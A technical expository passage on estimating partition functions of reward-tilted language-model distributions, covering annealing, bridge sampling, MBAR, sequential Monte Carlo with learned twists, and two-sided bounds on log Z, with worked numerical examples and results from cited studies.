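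Dorman and colleagues suggest infilling models, which can rewrite a span in the middle of a response while keeping the text on both sides. This preserves more of the text responsible for the reward, but the base model's probabilities no longer cancel, so the acceptance rule must compare its probabilities of the two complete responses, including the text after the span, and correct for the infilling model's probabilities. These probability ratios vary more for longer spans, so the acceptance rate again tends to fall with span length.

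A move can also be invalid because of how it limits response length. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing sampler that regenerates a suffix only up to the current response's length, so responses can get shorter but never longer. In a two-token example, the sampler ends up giving half its probability to an unfinished response that has zero probability under the target. The paper fixes this by letting every new suffix run to a common maximum length. In annealed importance sampling, a move with this fault would bias the estimate of Z, because the proof that the estimate is unbiased requires every move to preserve the distribution at its level.

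### Rewards with no intermediate values

Annealing loses most of its benefit when rewards are pass-or-fail. Every failing response has the same reward, so a stronger tilt does not favour failures that are nearly right, and the chain can find a correct answer only by chance. For the problem with a 1% pass rate, suppose a run has ten levels and its moves rewrite the complete response. The run includes a correct answer about 10% of the time, the same as ten draws from the base model.

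Dorman and colleagues advise against tilting by such yes-or-no measures and recommend a smoother score that correlates with the property of interest. For unsafe text, they suggest counting words that often occur in it. One can use such a score at the intermediate levels and still estimate the original Z, because Neal's method allows any sequence of distributions that ends at the target. The last steps must then replace the substitute score with the true reward, and the weights will vary widely if the two disagree.

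### Uses on language models so far

Few studies have applied annealing to language models. The closest to estimating Z is an experiment by Dorman and colleagues on TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters trained on children's stories. They wanted to know how often the model continues a fixed prompt with text that is very hard to read, or with text to which it assigns extremely high or low probability. For both readability and probability, they ran chains of 100-token completions through ten increasingly strong tilts in each direction, with 40,000 moves at each tilt. They then estimated Z at every tilt with a form of bridge sampling that pools samples from all the tilts, instead of multiplying weights along each run.

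With about 400 million generated tokens, Dorman and colleagues could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach with the same number. In the far tails, however, some estimates changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long, so they trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude. They could not check them against direct samples, because none fell that far out.

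Even with this small model, the chains mixed poorly. Those with a strong tilt towards hard-to-read text often got stuck repeating a single syllable, and Dorman and colleagues discarded the levels where parallel chains disagreed. Their rule of thumb is that the tilt stops being useful once b times the highest reward exceeds about one nat, whereas a correct answer in the experiments of Wang and colleagues contributes 15 nats.

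Parallel tempering is one way to free such chains. It runs a chain at every level simultaneously and sometimes proposes to swap the responses at neighbouring levels. For a reward tilt, the chance of accepting a swap between levels b < b′ is

min(1, exp((b′ − b)·(r(y) − r(y′)))),

where y is the response at b and y′ the one at b′. A better response found under the weaker tilt therefore always moves up. Samples from all the levels could then supply the ratios or the average rewards needed for log Z.

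Theodoropoulos and colleagues use parallel tempering on models with up to 9 billion parameters, to find good answers rather than to estimate Z. Their target is the base model's probability raised to a power α, which is a reward tilt with r = log π0 and strength α − 1. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 78.3% with swaps between chains and 76.7% with the same number of chains but no swaps. Spacing the levels so that all neighbouring pairs accepted swaps about equally often worked better than equal steps. The higher accuracy suggests that the chains find better responses, but it does not show that the chains visit responses in the right proportions, which is necessary for estimating log Z from these samples.

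## What is gained by combining samples from both ends, or from several models?

The base model rarely produces the high-reward responses that dominate Z, and the target rarely produces the low-reward responses typical of the base model. An estimate that uses samples from both requires only that the two sets overlap at intermediate rewards. In the Gaussian example, where βr has a standard deviation of 4, using both reduces the number of samples needed for a 10% error from 889 million to about 5,400, provided that half of the 5,400 come from the target.

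### The bridge identity

Let a(y) be a function of the response, for example a positive one, for which both averages below are finite and non-zero. Then

Z = E_π0[a(y)·exp(β r(x,y))] / E_π\*[a(y)].

The identity follows from substituting Z·π\* for π0·exp(βr) in the numerator, which makes the numerator Z times the denominator. The estimate of Z is the average of a·exp(βr) over base-model samples divided by the average of a over target samples. Meng and Wong (1996), in *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity*, studied which choices of a work best. They credit the physicist Charles Bennett, who used the identity in 1976 to compute free energies.

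Setting a = 1 makes the denominator 1 and gives plain importance sampling from the base model. Setting a = exp(−βr) makes the numerator 1 and gives the reciprocal estimate, or harmonic-mean estimate,

Z = 1 / E_π\*[exp(−βr)],

which uses only target samples.

The reciprocal estimate is unreliable because its average depends on low-reward responses that the target seldom produces. In the earlier pass-or-fail problem, with a 1% pass rate and β = 10, only 0.45% of the target's responses fail. A batch of 100 exact target samples contains no failing response 64% of the time. All the terms are then equal, and the estimate of log Z is 10 instead of 5.40. With a hard filter, the estimate of Z is 1 for every pass rate, because the target never produces a failing response.

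Importance sampling tends to underestimate log Z, and the reciprocal estimate tends to overestimate it. In the Gaussian example, where each estimate has a relative variance of 8.9 million per sample, averaging the two values of log Z, with half the samples at each end, gives the same error as using all the samples at one end.

### Meeting in the middle

With a = exp(−βr/2), the numerator becomes the base-model average of exp(βr/2) and the denominator the target average of exp(−βr/2). Each average relates one end to the tempered distribution at half the full tilt, which serves as a bridge between them and does not have to be sampled.

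In the Gaussian example, the exponent βr/2 has a standard deviation of 2, so the relative variance at each end is e⁴ − 1, or about 54, instead of e¹⁶ − 1. Meng and Wong analyze an equivalent example with two Gaussians four standard deviations apart, and compute the error with the best possible a.

| Function a | Source of the samples | Samples in total for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model | 889 million |
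| exp(−βr) | Target | 889 million |
| exp(−βr/2) | Half from each | 21,400 |
| Optimal | Half from each | 5,400 |

These figures assume independent, exact samples and a sample large enough for the first-order formula to hold.

### The optimal function

Shell (2009), in *Other free energy techniques*, explains that Bennett found his estimator by working out the expected error and minimising it. With n0 base samples and n1 target samples, the relative variance of the estimate is approximately the sum of the relative variances of the two averages. Rewriting both as averages over the target gives

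E_π\*[a²·g] / E_π\*[a]² − 1/n0 − 1/n1, where g = exp(βr)/(n0·Z) + 1/n1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[a]² is at most E[a²·g]·E[1/g]. The first term is therefore at least 1/E[1/g], and it reaches this minimum when a is proportional to 1/g. Constant factors in a cancel, so the optimal function is

a(y) = 1 / (n0 + n1·exp(βr − log Z)).

Bennett stated this result without proof, and Meng and Wong proved it. With equal sample sizes, a is nearly constant for rewards well below (1/β)·log Z, the threshold at which tilting leaves a response's probability unchanged. Well above the threshold, a falls like exp(−βr). The estimate thus treats low-reward responses as importance sampling does and high-reward ones as the reciprocal estimate does. Both a and a·exp(βr) are bounded, so no single response can contribute an enormous term to either average.

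The formula contains the unknown Z, so one starts from any positive guess, computes a, applies the bridge identity to get a new value of Z, and repeats. Meng and Wong prove that this iteration converges to the same answer from any starting point, and that each step brings the estimate closer to it. They report that in a later study by Meng and Schilling, two or three rounds were often enough, even from a very poor start. The rewards stay the same, so the iteration requires no further calls to the language model.

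The error still grows exponentially with distance. If the standard deviation of βr doubles to 8, the optimal estimate needs about 4 million samples for a 10% error, while annealing through very many levels would need 6,400 exact samples. The two approaches can be combined by applying the optimal formula to each pair of neighbouring levels. Chehab and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of estimators, this combination gives the smallest error for any fixed number of levels, but that its advantage over importance sampling disappears as the steps become very small.

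### When target samples are worth less than base samples

For pass-or-fail rewards, target samples may not be worth using even if drawing them takes no compute. With the 1% pass rate and β = 10, an equal split between base and target samples with the optimal a needs about 13,500 samples in total for a 10% error, whereas importance sampling needs only 9,800 from the base model. Each target sample carries less than half as much information about Z as a base sample, because it nearly always passes. With a hard filter and an a that depends only on the reward, the target samples cancel out, and the estimate is the fraction of base samples that pass.

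Bennett advised that dividing computer time about equally between the two ends is usually best. *A dynamic sampling strategy for two-sided free-energy estimation* (2009) instead optimises the split, because the ratio of samples from the two sides can strongly affect the error.

For graded rewards, target samples are hard to get. A Markov chain that regenerates suffixes gives correlated samples, so n1 overstates their effective number and the formula for a uses the wrong ratio of sample sizes. According to Meng and Wong's formula for widely separated ends, a tenfold mistake in this ratio raises the typical error by only about a third. The problem is more serious if the chain has not reached the target's important responses, because the denominator is then an average over the wrong distribution.

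### Using a policy in place of the target

It is tempting to use samples from a trained policy in the denominator. The result then converges to

Z·E_π\*[a] / E_π[a],

which generally differs from Z however many samples one draws. In the three-response example, with Z = 2.8 and a = exp(−βr/2), the policy that is close to the target gives 2.45. The policy that has nearly dropped response C gives 1.95.

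The remedy is to put the policy's own probabilities into the formula. Unlike the target, the policy is already normalised, and one can compute its probability for any response. Suppose a fraction s of the samples comes from the policy and the rest from the base model. Each sample, whichever model produced it, gets the weight

w(y) = π0(y|x)·exp(β r(x,y)) / [(1 − s)·π0(y|x) + s·π(y|x)].

The average of these weights is an unbiased estimate of Z, because the denominator is the probability of the response under the mixture of the two models. This estimate is a special case of Meng and Wong's identity for estimating one distribution's normalizing constant from samples of two others. It requires no iteration because both models' normalizing constants are known to be 1.

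| Samples | CV², policy near the target | CV², policy that has nearly dropped C |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.03 | 1,275 |
| Base model only | 13 | 13 |
| Half from each | 0.5 | 25 |

The mixture limits the harm from sampling with a poor model. With equal shares, it gives every response at least half the probability that either model gives it, so the mean squared weight is at most twice that of the better model. If the poor policy produces C, the mixture gives C a weight of 198, compared with 10,000 under the policy's probability alone. Averaging separate estimates from the two models would still include the weight of 10,000.

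The same formula extends to any number of models, with each model's probability multiplied by its share of the samples. The stronger outside model's solutions were so improbable under the base model that the estimate of log Z was at least 185 nats too low. If half the samples come from the base model instead, the outside model's solutions still contribute almost nothing, but the estimate is about as good as one from the base samples alone. The drawback is that every model has to score every response, including those that other models wrote.

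If some target samples are available, the policy can also replace the base model as the normalised end of the bridge. In the formulas, exp(βr) then becomes π0·exp(βr)/π, and the bridge gets shorter as the policy gets closer to the target. Meng and Wong describe similar work by DiCiccio and colleagues, who used a Gaussian approximation as the normalised end for statistical models. The errors in the log normalising constant were often about ten times smaller than with other methods.

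### Estimating Z by telling two sets of samples apart

The optimal bridge estimate is also the solution to a classification problem. Mix equal numbers of base and target samples, and ask for the probability that a given response came from the target. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(target | y) = π\*/(π\* + π0) = 1 / (1 + exp(log Z − βr)).

This is a logistic regression on βr in which the slope is known to be 1 and only the intercept, −log Z, is unknown. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Partition Function by Discriminance Sampling*, estimate Z by choosing the value that makes the true labels most likely. At this value, the probabilities of "target" add up to the actual number of target samples, or equivalently

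Σ_base P(target | y) = Σ_target P(base | y).

Multiplying both sides by Z and rearranging gives the bridge identity with the optimal a. Liu and colleagues learned after their paper was accepted that the statistician Charles Geyer had proposed the same idea in the early 1990s.

In the classification view, the precision of the estimate depends on how much the two sets of samples overlap. If they are hard to tell apart, a small change in log Z would noticeably worsen the predictions, so the data determine log Z precisely. If every target sample scores far above every base sample, any value of log Z in the gap classifies them almost perfectly. When we draw eight samples from each end in the pass-or-fail problem, all the base samples fail and all the target samples pass in 89% of batches. The estimate of log Z is then 5.0, halfway between 0 and β. This is close to the true value of 5.40 only by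 coincidence, since the same batch would also give 5.0 if the pass rate were 0.1% and log Z were 3.1.

We can at least partly detect this from the classifier's probabilities. Let γ be the average of P(target | y)·P(base | y) over the pooled samples. With N samples in total, half from each end, the relative variance of the estimate is about (1/γ − 4)/N, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the batch above, this formula gives a typical error of about 300%. Eight failing samples from the base model alone would all have the same weight, so the estimated error would be zero.

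Liu and colleagues also show that the classifier estimate is less sensitive to the shapes of the two distributions. For two Gaussians with the same centre, importance sampling has infinite variance if the proposal's standard deviation is at most about 0.71 times the target's, and the reciprocal estimate has infinite variance if the target's is at most about 0.71 times the proposal's. The classifier estimate has finite asymptotic variance for any two widths. In experiments on Gaussians, 10-by-10 grids of interacting variables and deep generative models, the classifier estimate consistently beat importance sampling, the reciprocal estimate and several ways of averaging them, although the averages used twice as many samples.

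### Several tilt strengths at once

Samples from many tempered distributions can all contribute to one calculation. Suppose we have N_k samples from the distribution with tilt b_k, for k = 1 to K. We pool them and treat them as draws from a single mixture, which gives one equation for each tilt:

Z(b_j) = Σ_i exp(b_j r_i) / [Σ_k N_k·exp(b_k r_i)/Z(b_k)].

The outer sum runs over all the pooled samples, and r_i is the reward of sample i. The unknown partition functions appear on both sides, so the K equations have to be solved together. The equations determine the Z values only up to a common factor. Including samples from the base model fixes this factor, since Z(0) = 1.

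Shirts and Chodera (2008) developed this estimator, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*. With two tilts, it reduces to Bennett's method. In the classification view, it predicts which of the K tilts produced each sample. Liu and colleagues found in their experiments that a chain of two-way classifiers between neighbouring distributions worked as well as one joint classifier, possibly because the neighbours were already close. *Simulating Normalizing Constants* (Gelman and Meng, 1998) connects bridge sampling with path sampling, a form of thermodynamic integration that results from using infinitely many bridges.

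The calculation requires only the samples' rewards. Summing 1/[Σ_k N_k·exp(b_k r_i)/Z(b_k)] over the samples in which an event occurs also gives the base model's probability of that event. A response from a strongly tilted model can therefore help estimate how often the base model would produce similar responses.

### A test on a language model

Dorman and colleagues used this estimator in their study of rare outputs from TinyStories-8M. One of their two rewards was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires:

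4.71·(characters per word) + 0.5·(words per sentence) − 21.43.

An index of 1 corresponds to ages five to six, and 14 to university students. The index was computed over the prompt and completion together and capped at 15, partly because the chains had got stuck on a few completions with extreme scores and high probability. The other reward was the log-probability of the completion. The main prompt was the opening of a children's story about an animal in a forest, cut off in the middle of the word "rhinoceros".

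For each reward, they ran ten parallel chains towards high values and ten towards low ones, with the moves and tilts described earlier. The chains produced about 8 million completions, and each move rewrote only 50 tokens on average. They added 200,000 ordinary samples from the base model, solved the equations with a standard software package, and converted the results into a histogram of the base model's probabilities. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million completions directly, using about the same number of tokens.

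(Their text gives the mixture weight of each tilt as 1/N_k. It should be proportional to N_k, as in the equations above and in their own formula for overlap.)

Direct sampling found readability scores only within the range of the model's training data, while the combined estimate extended well beyond it. In the tails, the combined estimate also had much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimated probabilities. The method also worked for four other prompts, with half as many moves per tilt, although for one of them it reached no further into the lower tail than direct sampling.

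Dorman and colleagues checked the chains and the estimates in several ways:

- They discarded the first 10% of each chain's samples, which might still depend on the starting point.
- To decide which tilts to discard, they used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between parallel chains with the variation within them. Removing the tilts where it reached 1.1 left about 7 million completions.
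- To get 96% confidence intervals, they resampled whole chains with replacement 100 times and repeated the entire calculation each time. Resampling single completions would have ignored the correlations within a chain.
- They measured the overlap between tilts as the average probability with which the K-way classifier would assign a sample from one tilt to another. They required at least 0.03 between neighbours, and all neighbouring pairs passed. If the tilts fell into two groups with no overlap, the samples could not determine the ratio of their partition functions.
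- They compared the changes from doubling the number of moves with the half-width of the confidence intervals, and found them slightly smaller or about the same size.

The last comparison suggests that the chains were still too short in the tails. Dorman and colleagues conclude that longer chains would help more than additional chains, which would not reduce the bias. The other checks cannot rule out that all the chains missed the same unusual completions, because every chain used the same kind of move.

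## How do token-by-token resampling and two-sided bounds work?

Sequential Monte Carlo generates K responses in parallel. After each token, it copies the partial responses that look likely to earn a high reward and drops others. Multiplying together the average weight from each step gives an unbiased estimate of Z. Zhao and colleagues applied this method to language models and added an upper bound on log Z to complement the lower bound that ordinary estimates provide. The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target, which is often hard to get when the tilt is strong.

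### Copying and dropping partial responses

Suppose a response passes a filter only if it gets six steps right, and the base model gets each step right one time in ten. The pass rate is one in a million, so estimating it to within 10% takes about 100 million complete responses. But if we can check each step as soon as the model has written it, we can start K responses, discard those that fail the first step, and replace them with copies of the survivors. We repeat this for all six steps and multiply the six survival rates, each about 0.1, to estimate the pass rate. The relative variance of this estimate is (1 + 9/K)^6 − 1, so 5,400 parallel responses are enough for a 10% error.

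The general method replaces the check with a twist function, ψ_t, which gives a positive score to s_t, the first t tokens of a response. The last of these tokens is y_t. The twist is 1 before the first token and exp(βr) for a complete response. If responses have at most T tokens, a run goes as follows.

1. Extend each of the K partial responses by one token, drawn from the proposal q.
2. Give each one the incremental weight w_t = [π0(y_t|s_{t−1}) / q(y_t|s_{t−1})] · [ψ_t(s_t) / ψ_{t−1}(s_{t−1})].
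3. Draw K partial responses from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to these weights.
4. Repeat until all the responses are complete.

The estimate of Z is the product over all T steps of the average weight at each step:

Ẑ = Π_{t=1}^{T} (1/K)·Σ_k w_t^(k).

As in annealing, each factor estimates the ratio of two neighbouring normalising constants, but here the intermediate distributions cover longer and longer beginnings of a response. (The product printed in the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues stops at T − 1, which leaves out the only step whose weight contains the actual reward. Their equation for the estimate has all T factors.)

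Resampling adds noise, so it isn't always worth doing at every step. The algorithm in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) tracks the effective sample size, which falls when a few weights dominate. If a run skips resampling, each response's weights multiply until the run next resamples. If it never resamples, the intermediate twists cancel and the method reduces to ordinary importance sampling.

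### Why the twists do not bias the estimate

Let Ẑ_t be the product of the first t average weights, and let s be any one of the partial responses after resampling at step t. Then for every function h,

E[Ẑ_t·h(s)] = Σ_{s_t} π0(s_t)·ψ_t(s_t)·h(s_t).

To prove this, suppose it holds at step t − 1. Resampling picks each partial response with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Multiplying by the average weight cancels that sum, which leaves the plain average of w_t·h. In the expectation of w_t·h, the proposal and the previous twist cancel, so the equation holds at step t. At the last step the twist is exp(βr), and setting h = 1 gives E[Ẑ] = Z.

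*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls weighted samples with this kind of property "properly weighted". It uses the property to speed up the calculation by replacing a slow sum over the whole vocabulary with a suitable random approximation, which leaves the intermediate targets unchanged.

### The best twist

The twist that minimises the variance is the average of exp(βr) over all the ways the base model might finish the response:

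ψ\*_t(s_t) = E_π0[exp(βr) | s_t].

This is the partition function of a longer prompt, made of the original prompt and the tokens written so far. Averaging it over the next token gives the exact twist one step earlier:

ψ\*_{t−1}(s_{t−1}) = Σ_{y_t} π0(y_t|s_{t−1})·ψ\*_t(s_t).

Exact twists alone do not remove the variance. The proposal must also match them, by drawing each token with probability proportional to π0(y_t|s_{t−1})·ψ_t(s_t). The incremental weight is then

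w_t = Σ_{y_t} π0(y_t|s_{t−1})·ψ_t(s_t) / ψ_{t−1}(s_{t−1}),

which does not depend on the token drawn. With exact twists, the numerator at every step after the first equals the denominator, so the weight is 1. At the first step the numerator is Z and the denominator is 1. Every run therefore returns exactly Z, even with K = 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient: each intermediate distribution must be the target's own distribution over partial responses, and the proposal must use the target's next-token probabilities.

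The earlier pass-or-fail problem, with a pass rate of 1% and β = 10, shows how much the quality of the twist matters. Suppose the base model chooses the right method 10% of the time and, when it does, reaches the correct answer 10% of the time, while the wrong method never succeeds. The exact twist is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 22,026 ≈ 2,204 after the right method and 1 after the wrong one. The table treats the choice of method and the rest of the response as two steps, and uses the standard variance formula for large K.

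| Twist ratio, right method to wrong | Proposal | Relative variance times K | Parallel responses for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | Base model | 98 | 9,800 |
| 2,204 to 1 (exact) | Base model | 18 | 1,800 |
| 2.7 to 1 | Base model | 51 | 5,100 |
| 1 to 10 | Base model | 910 | 91,000 |
| 2,204 to 1 (exact) | Matched to the twist | 0 | 1 |

A twist that gives higher values to the wrong method makes resampling about nine times worse than not resampling, because resampling then discards most of the responses that could have succeeded. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because the few that remain receive very large weights later.

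The ratio of 2.7 to 1 comes from multiplying the average reward after each choice, 0.1 or 0, by β and exponentiating the result. This differs from averaging exp(βr), and it greatly undervalues a beginning that rarely succeeds but has a large weight when it does. Zhao and colleagues identify this mismatch in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023), which adjusts next-token probabilities by an exponentiated average reward. They also warn that a reward model for complete responses is not a valid substitute for the exact twist when applied to unfinished ones.

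### Where practical twists come from

Computing exact twists would mean solving the original problem for every possible beginning of a response. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that people therefore design twists by hand or learn them. For example, a hand-written twist for producing a particular grammatical construction can favour unfinished sentences that already contain words typical of it. A poorly chosen twist affects the variance of the estimates but does not change the target distribution.

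Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to supply the twist. Their method, contrastive twist learning, raises the twists of partial responses from the target and lowers those of partial responses from the current intermediate distribution. At step t, the direction of the update is

E_π\*[∇ log ψ_t(s_t)] − E_π_t[∇ log ψ_t(s_t)],

where π_t is the distribution proportional to π0·ψ_t. Training stops changing the twists when the two distributions agree. Since target samples are usually unavailable, the method approximates the first average with importance-weighted responses, using the true reward for the final weights. If none of the sampled responses earns a high reward, training has little to learn from. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) builds on this approach.

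One can also estimate the twist while generating text, by sampling several continuations of each candidate and averaging. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) analyses a method that does this for targets proportional to a power of the base model's probability. The paper lists three ways the method departs from the exact construction: it estimates the twist from a finite sample, works in blocks of tokens, and uses only the top k candidates. Using only the top k would bias an estimate of Z in the same way as top-p sampling.

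The token scores of a trained policy are unreliable as twists. A policy only has to rank the possible next tokens after a given beginning, so multiplying all their scores by the same number doesn't change the policy. But that number does affect resampling, which compares different beginnings. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with scores learned this way could give worse bounds on log Z than the same policy without resampling.

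### An upper bound from an exact sample

Because Ẑ is unbiased, the logarithm of Ẑ from an ordinary run is a lower bound on log Z in expectation. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) gives a matching upper bound for statistical models. The method starts from an exact sample of the target and runs annealing or sequential Monte Carlo backwards. The average weight is then an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so its negative logarithm is an upper bound on log Z in expectation.

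An upper bound on Z is harder to get than a lower bound, because a lower bound only requires finding some responses with large weights, while an upper bound requires ruling out others that the search has missed. An exact sample helps because it falls in each region with probability equal to that region's share of Z. If a search has missed 95% of Z, an exact sample has a 95% chance of landing in the missing part.

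Zhao and colleagues run the method forwards and reserve one of the K places for the exact sample. At each step, that place gets the exact sample's next token, and the other places get tokens drawn from the proposal. Resampling always keeps one copy of the exact sample and fills the remaining K − 1 places as usual, possibly with more copies of it. The average of log Ẑ over such runs is at least log Z.

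The reason is easiest to see without resampling. Put one target sample in a random position among K responses and draw the others from q. The probability of a particular batch is

(1/K)·Σ_k π\*(y_k)·Π_{j≠k} q(y_j) = [Π_j q(y_j)]·Ẑ/Z.

Including a target sample therefore multiplies the probability of each batch by Ẑ/Z. The average of 1/Ẑ over these batches is at most 1/Z, so E[log Ẑ] ≥ log Z by Jensen's inequality. Zhao and colleagues prove the same relation for runs with resampling.

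For the pass-or-fail problem, with log Z = 5.40 and the base model as proposal, the two bounds without resampling are:

| Samples in each batch | Expected log Ẑ, ordinary batches | Expected log Ẑ, one exact target sample included |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 7.94 |
| 100 | 3.64 | 5.96 |
| 1,000 | 5.35 | 5.45 |

Most ordinary batches of eight contain only wrong answers, but the exact target sample is correct 99.6% of the time. A batch that includes the exact sample therefore gives a very different result, which reveals the error.

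Both bounds concern averages, but single runs also have probabilistic bounds. An ordinary run has at most an e^−b chance of overestimating log Z by more than b nats, and a run with an exact sample has at most the same chance of underestimating it by that much. Grosse and colleagues conclude that once the two estimates agree to within about 1 nat, they are very unlikely to be wrong by more than a few nats.

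The gap between the expected bounds also limits how far the sampler is from the target. The gap equals the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the complete records of the two kinds of run. Discarding part of a record cannot increase either divergence. So if we choose one response from an ordinary run with probability proportional to its final weight, the two divergences between that response's distribution and the target add up to no more than the gap. In the example with 1,000 samples, that sum is at most 0.10 nats. A single draw from the base model, by contrast, is a poor substitute for a target sample, since KL(π\*‖π0) is 4.6 nats.

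The upper bound fails if the supposedly exact sample is only approximate. If the sample came from a Markov chain that had never reached a correct answer, both kinds of eight-sample batch would usually give the same estimate, 0.

### Where exact samples come from

If the reward has a known maximum, r_max, rejection sampling can produce exact samples from the target. It draws responses from the base model and accepts each with probability exp(β(r − r_max)). Each accepted sample takes exp(β·r_max)/Z draws on average. For the pass-or-fail problem this is about 100 draws, and a stronger tilt hardly changes the number, because every correct answer earns the maximum reward and is always accepted.

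Graded rewards are much less favourable. In the Gaussian example, where βr has a standard deviation of 4, the procedure accepts about one response in nine million if the reward is capped at six standard deviations above the mean. Without a known maximum reward, the procedure has no valid acceptance probability.

Grosse and colleagues use another source of exact samples, simulated data. Their targets are distributions over the hidden causes of observed data. If one draws the causes from the model and then generates data from them, those causes are an exact sample from the target distribution given that data. Zhao and colleagues use the same idea for infilling, where a model writes the text between a prompt and a given continuation. They have the base model write 25 tokens and treat the last 10 as the given continuation, so the first 15 are an exact sample of the missing text.

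The drawback is that simulation supplies an exact sample only for a continuation that the base model wrote, not for one that someone else picked. In 2015, Grosse and colleagues knew of no accurate upper bounds for real data. They suggested testing a method on similar simulated data, which gives a rough indication of its accuracy but no guarantee.

The same difficulty arises with strong tilts. One of Zhao and colleagues' targets multiplies the base model's probability by p^β, where p is a classifier's probability that a text is toxic. At β = 1 this is an ordinary conditional distribution, and accepting each response with probability p gives exact samples. They report that at β = 10 they could no longer get exact samples or an upper bound. Rejection sampling would still be valid in principle, because p^10 never exceeds 1, but it would accept a text with p = 0.5 only once in 1,024 attempts on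 average.

### Tests on small models

In April 2024, Zhao and colleagues published experiments that used small models and responses of 10 to 20 tokens. The first test targeted ten-token continuations of "Once upon a time, there was a" from TinyStories-33M that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of draws. The researchers trained the twists for 5,000 updates with batches of 1,000, then repeated every estimate 20 times, using a different exact sample for each upper bound.

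Plain importance sampling from the base model generally found no qualifying continuation, so its lower bound was useless. With 10^−16 added to the filter to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the bound stayed near −36 nats. When samples were still drawn from the base model but resampled using learned twists, the upper and lower bounds eventually met. With a proposal matched to the twists, they met with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

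Resampling made no visible difference once the proposal matched the twists, so most of the benefit in this test came from learning a good proposal. Ordinary importance sampling could use that proposal just as well.

The comparison also leaves out training, which used about 5 million sampled continuations (5,000 batches of 1,000). If one continuation in 300,000 qualifies, 5 million plain draws would contain about 17 that qualify, enough to estimate Z to within about 25%. Learned twists are worth training when people reuse them for many samples or when the event is much rarer, although a rarer event also makes it harder to find the first successful example during training.

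Later work has applied the method to other normalising constants. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) studies language models whose output a program converts from one unit to another, such as from bytes to words. It uses sequential Monte Carlo to estimate the probability that the converted text starts with a given string, and proves that one version of the estimator is unbiased. It uses simple models with computable answers as ground truth.

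### Measuring how close a policy is to the target

Zhao and colleagues used bounds on log Z and exact target samples to measure the KL divergence between a trained model q and the target π\* in both directions. They compared six ways of training q, two of which train a policy directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, minimises KL(q‖π\*). Distributional policy gradients (DPG), introduced by Parshakova and colleagues, minimises KL(π\*‖q). The other four, which include contrastive twist learning, learn twists and use the proposal matched to those twists as q.

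The toxicity task weighted 20-token stories by the classifier's probability of toxicity. The sentiment task used GPT-2 Medium to generate the beginning of a one-star product review, and the third task was infilling. The table gives the divergences for PPO, DPG and contrastive twists in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Training method | KL(q‖π\*) | KL(π\*‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | PPO | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |
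| Toxicity | DPG | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| Toxicity | Contrastive twists | 1.11 ± 0.05 | 1.07 ± 0.02 |
| Sentiment | PPO | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.87 ± 0.20 |
| Sentiment | DPG | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.01 |
| Sentiment | Contrastive twists | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.47 ± 0.01 |
| Infilling | PPO | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 14.07 ± 0.50 |
| Infilling | DPG | 13.27 ± 0.44 | 4.90 ± 0.03 |
| Infilling | Contrastive twists | 23.93 ± 0.34 | 8.87 ± 0.05 |

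On toxicity, PPO has the lowest KL(q‖π\*) of the three and the highest KL(π\*‖q), as one would expect from a policy that generates good target responses but misses some kinds of them. Estimating Z takes roughly exp(KL(π\*‖q)) samples. For an infilling problem with the average divergence, that is about 130 for DPG, 7,100 for contrastive twists and 1.3 million for PPO.

DPG benefited from exact target samples during training on the infilling task, while PPO used none. In a separate toxicity test with equal numbers of training samples, replacing approximate target samples with exact ones lowered DPG's KL(π\*‖q) from 2.48 to 1.50 nats. DPG's lead on infilling may therefore not carry over to problems where exact samples are unavailable.

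### How an error in log Z distorts the measurements

The two divergences contain log Z with opposite signs. The earlier formula for KL(q‖π\*) adds it, while the formula for the other direction subtracts it:

KL(π\*‖q) = E_π\*[log(π0/q) + βr] − log Z.

If the estimate of log Z is too low by 0.5 nats, the measured KL(q‖π\*) is too small by 0.5 and the measured KL(π\*‖q) is too large by 0.5. Their sum is unaffected. The estimate log Ẑ is usually biased downwards, which makes a policy look closer to the target by the first measure and further away by the second.

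Zhao and colleagues used one value of log Z for all methods on a task so that an error in it would not change the ranking of methods within a column of the table. For toxicity, they computed four upper and four lower bounds with 500 samples each, took the average midpoint, and then used the median over all methods and training runs. They describe the bounds as generally tight.

Comparisons between the two columns are more sensitive, because an error in the estimate of log Z changes the difference between them by twice its size. PPO's two toxicity results differ by 0.34 nats, so an estimate that was 0.17 nats too low would account for the whole difference, and both true divergences would be 1.15. PPO would still have a higher KL(π\*‖q) than DPG.

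Estimating log Z separately with each policy can change how the policies rank. In the earlier three-response example, the policy that had nearly dropped response C usually appears to have a KL(π‖π\*) of zero, which makes it look better than the policy that is close to the target. Its KL(π\*‖π) appears to be 3.08 nats instead of 2.64.

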